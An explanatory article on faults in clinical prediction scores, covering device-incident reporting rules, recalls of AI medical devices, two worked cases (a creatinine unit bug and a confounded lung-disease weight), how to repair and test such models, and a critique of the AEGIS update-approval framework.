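The American rows below follow the FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements*, and the European row follows the 2017 regulation.

| Who | What | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| US manufacturer | Deaths and serious injuries; malfunctions likely to cause either if they happened again | FDA | 30 calendar days |
| US manufacturer | Events that need action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm, or that the FDA has designated | FDA | 5 working days |
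| US importer | Deaths and serious injuries | FDA and manufacturer | 30 calendar days |
| US importer | Malfunctions likely to cause either if they happened again | Manufacturer | 30 calendar days |
| US hospital | Deaths | FDA and manufacturer | 10 working days |
| US hospital | Serious injuries | Manufacturer, or the FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | 10 working days |
| EU manufacturer | Serious incidents | National authority | 15 days; 10 for a death or an unexpected serious decline in health; 2 for a serious public health threat |

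American hospitals also send the FDA a summary of their reports every January. A doctor's office does not count as a hospital under these rules.

The deadlines start when the hospital or manufacturer becomes aware of the event. A hospital counts as aware once any of its medical staff, such as a ward nurse, has the information. A manufacturer generally counts as aware once any employee is, including someone answering a support line. A serious injury is one that threatens life, causes permanent damage or needs treatment to prevent permanent damage.

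American hospitals do not have to report a malfunction that has hurt nobody, even if it could kill a patient if it happened again. They can report it voluntarily through MedWatch, the FDA's reporting programme, and should at least tell the vendor, which may then have to report it.

Another voluntary route opened in August 2026, as Taylor reported in *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors* (2026). ECRI, an American nonprofit, has collected reports of medical technology problems since 1972 and now accepts reports of suspected AI errors, including ones that staff caught in time. It also accepts reports on tools that are not legally devices. Reporting is free and confidential. ECRI's engineers and clinicians investigate each report, tell the sender what they found, and issue a public warning if they identify a hazard. This suits a case like Puzzle B, where nobody may have been hurt and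 the vendor may deny that anything is wrong. A report to ECRI does not replace a mandatory one.

ECRI also surveyed 124 people, most of them responsible for quality, safety or compliance. In the past year, 31% had seen an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine per cent said an error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The sample is too small to give a rate for hospitals in general, but the share who were unsure is striking because most respondents have jobs that involve noticing errors.

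A report to the FDA records a suspicion about a device and does not establish that the device caused harm. Reuters describes a system that shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. In roughly its first three years, the FDA received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. After the maker added machine learning in 2021, the agency received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and other adverse events. The current owner says there is no credible evidence linking the AI to any injury. These counts are not enough to establish whether there is a link without the number of operations in each period, and the reports may be incomplete.

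### Recalls of AI devices

Recalls are a stricter measure than reports, because a company or regulator has decided that a device needs correcting. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) checked 950 AI devices against the FDA's recall database in November 2024 and found 182 recall events affecting 60 of the devices (6.3%).

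Manufacturers attributed 109 of the 182 recall events to diagnostic or measurement errors and 44 to a delay or loss of function. In 79 cases (43.4%), the recall came within a year of the device's clearance, about twice the rate for all devices that went through the same process. That process, 510(k), relies on similarity to a device already on the market and does not require prospective tests on people. At the end of the study, 108 recalls were still unresolved.

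Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, and devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds. The researchers suggest that investors may push public companies to launch early. These companies may also sell more widely, which would give more people the chance to notice a fault.

These figures are probably a poor guide to how often clinical models have odd weights. The category of diagnostic or measurement errors combines unit mistakes with learned patterns. Lee and colleagues also excluded software updates that companies had not labelled as recalls. A vendor can change a coefficient in a routine update, so the recall rate could be low even if vendors had made many such corrections.

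### The verdicts on the two puzzles

Puzzle A is a bug and a defect. The missing unit conversion violates the vendor's specification and raises the example patient's displayed risk by almost 70 percentage points, far outside any sensible tolerance. The harm is also serious, because staff who see high scores everywhere will stop responding to them.

The behaviour is a defect even if hospital B connected the score wrongly, though that error is relevant to who should pay. Laboratories in many countries report creatinine in micromoles, so the vendor could have foreseen the mistake, and its own limit of 10 hid the impossible values. If the score may have contributed to a patient's death, an American hospital would have 10 working days to report it. If nobody has been hurt, only the vendor might have to report the fault, depending on how likely it is to cause a death or serious injury if it happens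 again.

Puzzle B is a learned pattern, not a bug, because the live system applies the coefficient correctly and the training records are accurate. The pattern is tolerable for forecasting how many patients will deteriorate under present care, as long as the hospital has the same early-review rule as the training hospitals. In a hospital without that rule, the pattern does not hold for new patients from the start.

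If the score decides who gets an early review, the negative weight is a defect, because it takes reviews away from the patients who benefit most. Many hospitals will use a ward score as something between a forecast and a decision. If lung patients keep their automatic reviews and a high score only adds other patients to the team's list, the weight does little damage. If a manager later drops the automatic reviews because they believe the score will identify anyone who needs one, the weight becomes a defect even though the software hasn't changed.

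## Repairing the system and checking the repair

A repair has to fix the fault where it arose. Hospital B needs a unit conversion in its data feed, which retraining the model would not provide. Nothing is broken in Puzzle B, so the right change depends on what the hospital wants the score to do.

| Repair | Suits | Cost or side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the feed and recompute past scores | A bug in deployment | Staff have already acted on some of the old scores |
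| Correct the training table and retrain | A bug in the training data | Every weight may move, so everything needs testing again |
| Edit or delete a term | An additive model with one bad term | Similar patterns elsewhere in the model remain |
| Force a direction | A wrong sign or a dip caused by noise | The effect becomes flat, not correct |
| Drop an input and retrain | Leakage, or an input people judge unacceptable | Related inputs may carry the same pattern |
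| Add the missing treatment or confounder | A treatment effect on the label, or confounding | Somebody has to decide what value to enter for new patients |
| Change the label and retrain | A proxy label, as in the care-management software | The vendor needs new outcome data, and old and new scores aren't comparable |
| Narrow the intended use | A pattern that is sound for some decisions only | It works only if staff keep to the limits |
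| Leave the model alone and document the finding | A sound pattern and a mistaken expectation | Without the document, somebody may "fix" it later |

### Correcting the feed at hospital B

Dividing every creatinine result by 88.4 corrects the scores only while the laboratory reports in micromoles per litre. If it later switches to milligrams per decilitre, the software will still divide, the creatinine term will shrink almost to zero, and the example patient's risk will show as 5.8% instead of 8.3%. Slightly low scores attract fewer complaints than a ward full of red flags, so this second bug could last longer than the first.

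Laboratory messages normally include the unit with the number. It is safer to convert according to that unit and to withhold the score if the unit is missing or unfamiliar. A range check, such as rejecting any creatinine above 30 mg/dL, adds protection.

The hospital then recomputes the past scores from the inputs as they stood at the time. It should store the new scores beside the old ones, because overwriting them would destroy the record of what staff saw.

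### Editing a term

In an additive model, developers can change one input's effect without changing the others. Caruana and colleagues describe repairing the asthma term in their pneumonia model by either deleting it or redrawing it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. They had shifted each term to average zero across the training patients, so deleting one doesn't bias the predictions overall.

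The ward score's lung disease term averages 0.15 × −0.38, or −0.057, so deleting it raises the average predicted risk among the vendor's training patients from 8.84% to 9.25%. The vendor can correct this by lowering the starting value from −4.0 to −4.057.

Terms for pairs of inputs need the same attention. The pneumonia model had 56 terms, 10 of them for pairs. One of those pairs was age and cancer, so deleting only the cancer term would leave part of cancer's effect in place.

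A neural network has no separate term to edit. For the networks in the original pneumonia project, Caruana and colleagues list three possible repairs: removing the asthma input, retraining without the asthma patients, or recording every asthma patient as having died. A network trained without asthma patients would probably score them much like other patients, which amounts to setting the asthma term to zero. Recording them all as dead makes the model treat intensive care the same as death. The equivalent change in the ward score would push every lung patient's predicted risk towards 100%.

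These repairs only address patterns that someone has noticed. Caruana and colleagues give the example of pregnant women, who might also get aggressive treatment for pneumonia and so appear to be at low risk. A network that had learned this could advise sending them home, and correcting the asthma pattern would not help them. This is why the project chose logistic regression, which had learned the same asthma pattern but showed it as a coefficient that anyone could change. On one of the project's datasets, this choice lowered ranking accuracy substantially, from 0.86 to 0.77. An odd weight is therefore a reason to search for others with the same cause before repairing any of them. In the pneumonia data, that search would have led to chronic lung disease and chest pain.

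### Why zero is the wrong number for Puzzle B

Suppose the example patient has chronic lung disease. The ward score gives a risk of 5.8%. Deleting the lung disease term raises it to 8.3%, or to 7.9% if the vendor also corrects the starting value. The new figure looks reasonable because it matches the score of a similar patient without the disease.

But a hospital deciding who needs an early review has to know the risk without one. In the Puzzle B records, an early review cut the risk by three quarters, and lung disease doubled it. If both effects hold for this patient, the risk without a review is about 18%. The lung disease weight would have to be about +0.88 to produce that figure.

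The difference matters when the intensive-care team can review only 4,400 of 20,000 patients early and starts with the highest scores. As before, suppose that patients are alike on the other four inputs and the team chooses at random among patients with equal scores.

| How the team chooses | Example lung patient's score | Patients who deteriorate |
|---|---|---|
| Original score | 5.8% | 1,970 |
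| Score with the lung disease term deleted | 8.3% | About 1,920 |
| Score for the risk without an early review | 18% | 1,745 |
| Existing rule, with no score | None | 1,768 |

Deleting the term prevents only about 50 of the 202 extra deteriorations that the original score would cause. It also removes the odd sign that made someone investigate.

Forcing a direction has the same weakness. A monotonic constraint, applied during training, prevents the score from falling as a given input rises. A boosted-tree program rejects any split that would break this rule. In the ward score, the value that best fits the data is −0.38, and the best value the constraint allows is zero. The method is more useful against dips in a curve, such as the fall in risk at very high creatinine levels in the Boston intensive-care records. The constrained curve would level off there, so the sickest patients would no longer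 score below moderately sick ones, though it might still understate their risk. The constraint is unsuitable for temperature because both extremes are dangerous.

### Dropping an input

When a vendor deletes an input and retrains, other inputs can pick up its effect on the score. Suppose the ward score also had an input for inhalers, with a weight of zero, and that 80% of patients with lung disease used inhalers, compared with 5% of other patients. About 74% of inhaler users would then have lung disease, compared with 4% of non-users. If the vendor dropped lung disease and retrained, inhalers would get a weight of roughly −0.38 × 0.70, or −0.27.

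If the vendor removed lung disease from the model, most of the pattern would survive through inhaler use, which no clinician had been asked about. The vendor could remove inhalers too, but steroid tablets or past admissions might then take their place, and each deletion removes some real information. It is better to keep the lung disease column in the test data after removing it from the model, so that the vendor can still compare the scores of patients with and without the disease.

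### Adding the treatment as an input

The vendor could instead retrain the ward score with early review as an input. The live system would then need a value for that input before anyone has decided whether to call the team, and the value chosen changes what the score means.

| Value entered for early review | Meaning of the score | Example patient with lung disease | Same patient without it |
|---|---|---|---|
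| No | Risk if the team does not come | 18% | 9.0% |
| Yes | Risk if the team comes | 4.5% | 2.2% |
| The usual chance of a review | Risk under present care | 5.8% | 8.3% |

Entering "no" for everyone suits decisions about reviews, and entering the usual chance of a review suits bed planning. Entering whatever the record shows is the natural choice for a programmer, but it is the most dangerous, because the lung patient's risk would fall from 18% to 4.5% as soon as someone booked a review, and a nurse who saw the low score might cancel the review.

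The figure for "no" is also the least certain. Only 300 of the vendor's 3,000 lung patients went without an early review, and 60 of them deteriorated. With so few patients, the true risk could be anywhere from about 15% to 25%. The 300 may also have been unusual, since the team was supposed to see all lung patients. Records from before the early-review rule would be a better source.

### Narrowing the use

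Puzzle B has a repair that needs no new model. The hospital keeps its rule that every lung patient gets an early review, and uses the score only to add other patients to the team's list. The vendor adds to its statement of intended use that the score assumes early review of lung patients and must not replace it. The hospital can do its part in a day, while the vendor works on a score that estimates the risk patients would face without early review.

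A later manager might drop the rule, so the software should show the limit beside the score and add lung patients to the list automatically.

The hospital should leave the model unchanged for bed planning under the existing rule. Its record of the finding should give the reason for the negative weight, the evidence, and the change in care that would make the weight wrong.

### Testing the repaired system

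The analyst first reruns the cases people complained about. At hospital B, the example patient should now score 8.3% instead of 77%. But a programmer who has studied those cases may have made a repair that works only for them, so the analyst also needs fresh cases from the same wards.

Next, before running the saved test patients, the analyst writes down which scores should change and by how much. After the unit correction, every score at hospital A should stay the same to the last decimal place.

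The analyst then checks performance and calibration (the agreement between predicted and observed risk) in each important subgroup. To check calibration, the analyst adds up the predicted risks to get the expected number of deteriorations and compares it with the observed number. In 95% of cases, the difference due to chance is no more than about twice the square root of the expected number. A subgroup with 25 expected deteriorations could therefore have between 15 and 35 by chance alone.

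An ordinary calibration test would favour the wrong score for Puzzle B, as with the pneumonia model. The original score predicts the 195 deteriorations among the vendor's lung patients, whereas a score for the risk without an early review predicts about 600. The fair test uses new patients who had no early review and adjusts for how ill they were.

Finally, the analyst scores the same patients with the old and new versions and counts those who cross a treatment threshold. Suppose hospital B's alert fires at 15% and it has scored 2,000 patients since installation. With the wrong units, 1,990 were above the threshold, and with the right ones, 260 are. This bug could only raise a score, so 1,730 patients crossed downwards and none upwards. The analyst should always count each direction separately, because if 40 patients cross upwards and 40 downwards, the number of alerts stays the same although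 80 people would get different care.

The same comparison shows that deleting the lung disease term is a weak repair. With a 15% threshold, the example lung patient's score after the deletion would not trigger an alert, but a score of 18% would.

### Past patients and current users

For each patient whose score changed, the hospital should ask whether the wrong score could have affected a decision and whether anything can still be done about it. Patients who could still benefit from a different treatment come first, as in the QRISK2 review. The hospital should also contact patients who were harmed, even if nothing more can be done for them. A changed score alone is not enough reason to contact the remaining patients, because doing so would mostly cause worry.

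The bug did not suppress any alerts at hospital B, but staff had stopped believing them, so the patients most at risk were the 260 whose corrected scores still warranted one. Clinicians should read those records first, looking for slow responses followed by harm. They should also do a smaller check of patients who had unnecessary tests or transfers because of a false alarm.

If a hospital had used the original ward score to allocate early reviews, it might be unable to tell which patients were harmed. Based on the figures from Puzzle B, about 120 of every 185 lung patients who deteriorated would not have done so under the old rule, but the records can't show which ones. The honest course is to explain this to all the lung patients who deteriorated.

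Users need to know which scores were wrong, in which direction and between which dates, and what to do now. For hospital B, the message might read: "Scores before 20 May were far too high because of a unit error. Please disregard them. About one patient in eight now sets off an alert, and each alert needs a response." The display should mark the date of the repair, or a nurse looking at a patient's trend may mistake the correction for a recovery. The vendor should warn its other customers, regardless of its legal reporting duties.

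### Watching for a recurrence

Hospitals cannot rely on regulators' databases to reveal a gradual decline. According to a review of 943 adverse events involving AI devices, cited in *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026), a slow shift in data or performance is not a reportable event. Such shifts are normal, and possible causes include more accurate measuring technology and changes in the population (Rotalinti et al., 2026).

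Three weekly checks would catch most repeats of Puzzle A:

- The median and the share of missing values for each input, separately for each hospital. A double conversion would move the median creatinine from 1.0 to 0.01.
- The average attribution for each input, measured against the training patients. The original bug raised creatinine's average, but a double conversion would lower it to about −0.44, so the monitor has to watch for falls as well as rises.
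- The alert rate. If 13% of patients normally set off an alert and the hospital scores 300 a week, it should expect 39 alerts, and usually between 27 and 51.

None of these would detect a change in the care behind Puzzle B. If the team stopped reviewing lung patients early, their ages, blood test results and scores on arrival could all stay the same while more of them deteriorated. The hospital therefore has to track the share of lung patients who get an early review, even though the score doesn't use it, and compare predicted with observed deterioration among lung patients.

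### Change control plans

A manufacturer may need a regulator's permission to update a medical device. Farhad Abtahi of the Karolinska Institute told the Greek news site Newsbeast that most AI devices are locked after approval and do not learn from new data, so each improvement requires retraining and validation.

In the United States, a manufacturer can ask the FDA to authorise changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the intended changes, how they will be made and tested, and their likely effects. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make changes within its limits without another submission. The agency first issued final guidance on these plans for AI software in December 2024, according to the references in *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026). Afdideh and colleagues use the August 2025 version.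 The EU's AI Act has a similar provision for changes the manufacturer documented beforehand, although it remains unclear what counts as a "substantial modification" that needs a new assessment.

A plan covers only the changes it describes. Retraining on newer patients with the same inputs and label is easy to describe in advance, but it would leave Puzzle B's coefficient almost unchanged. A new label, a new input for early review or a different intended use would probably fall outside such a plan, so the repairs that address the cause may take the longest to approve.

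### AEGIS

Change control plans leave manufacturers to work out the decision rules. AEGIS, a framework that Abtahi and his colleagues developed at Karolinska, supplies a set. Newsbeast reported that *npj Digital Medicine* published it on 13 October 2026, but the results below come from the March 2026 preprint. The framework supports a manufacturer's decision and has no authority to approve a device.

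Whenever the manufacturer retrains a model, AEGIS tests the new version on a fixed set of patients and puts it in one of four categories. A separate alarm goes off if the version already in use falls below a safety limit on new patients, does clearly worse on them than on the fixed set, or receives inputs that have changed drastically.

Afdideh and colleagues tried this on a sepsis model with records from 20,336 intensive-care patients, keeping 4,067 as the fixed set. In the rules below, sensitivity is the share of sepsis patients the model flags, and specificity is the share of other patients it does not flag.

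| Decision | Main rule in the sepsis test | Times in 11 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Reject | Sensitivity below 0.65 | 1 |
| Clinical review | Sensitivity below 0.66, specificity below 0.60, or sensitivity more than 0.015 below the first approved version | 1 |
| Conditional approval, with closer monitoring | 30% to 70% of 34 monitored inputs have shifted, or there are concerns about fairness or explanations | 1 |
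| Approve | None of the above | 8 |

The first six rounds used ordinary data from one hospital, and AEGIS approved all six versions. The researchers designed the other five rounds to produce particular decisions. Adding patients from a second hospital shifted 14 of the 34 inputs and led to conditional approval. Corrupting the labels and inputs of 25,000 records cut sensitivity to 0.428, which led to a rejection and an alarm. The test shows that the rules can produce every category of decision, but it doesn't measure how often those decisions would be right in practice. The model also used measurements from each patient's whole stay, so its accuracy doesn't show how well it would give early warning.

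One AEGIS approval seems to break the framework's own rule. The first approved version had a sensitivity of 0.723. A later version, with a sensitivity of 0.702, went to clinical review because the fall of 0.021 exceeded the tolerance of 0.015. AEGIS then approved the next version, although its sensitivity had fallen further, to 0.697.

The tolerance is also very small for the amount of data. If 8.8% of the fixed set had sepsis, as in the first training set, sensitivity depends on about 360 patients, and a fall of 0.021 means missing only seven or eight more of them. Afdideh and colleagues recommend confidence intervals instead of simple cut-offs when there are fewer than about 500 patients to test on. It would be wiser to apply that threshold to the number of patients with the disease.

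An approved version can still sharply change how many patients are flagged. Between the ninth and tenth rounds, sensitivity rose from 0.697 to 0.824, but specificity fell from 0.956 to 0.856. At a sepsis prevalence of 8.8%, the share of patients flagged would double from about 10% to 20%. AEGIS approved both versions because both were well above the specificity limit. A hospital should therefore also limit how much the alert rate can change between versions.

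The second test used a model that outlines brain tumours on scans, with the intermediate categories switched off. AEGIS rejected the first two versions because their overlap with experts' outlines was below the minimum of 0.676, and approved the next five, two of them with alarms. It rejected the last five, which were all above the minimum, because none matched the best approved version's 0.742; the closest scored 0.723. Overlap varied so much between the 200 test patients that each average has a standard error of about 0.022. Comparing versions patient by patient would be more precise, but requiring each update to match the previous best, with no allowance for chance, may reject good updates after one lucky result.

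One of the framework's two larger gaps in handling odd weights is its drift score, which is the share of inputs that have shifted. A unit error in one of 34 inputs scores 0.03, far below the 0.30 needed for closer monitoring, so Puzzle A could go undetected unless it also damaged performance enough to break another rule. Hospitals need a separate limit for each important input.

The other gap is in the fixed test set. If the set records outcomes under present care, the original ward score will perform better on it than a score that correctly estimates the risk patients would face without an early review. The vendor would have to build a test set for the new purpose before AEGIS could compare the two scores fairly.
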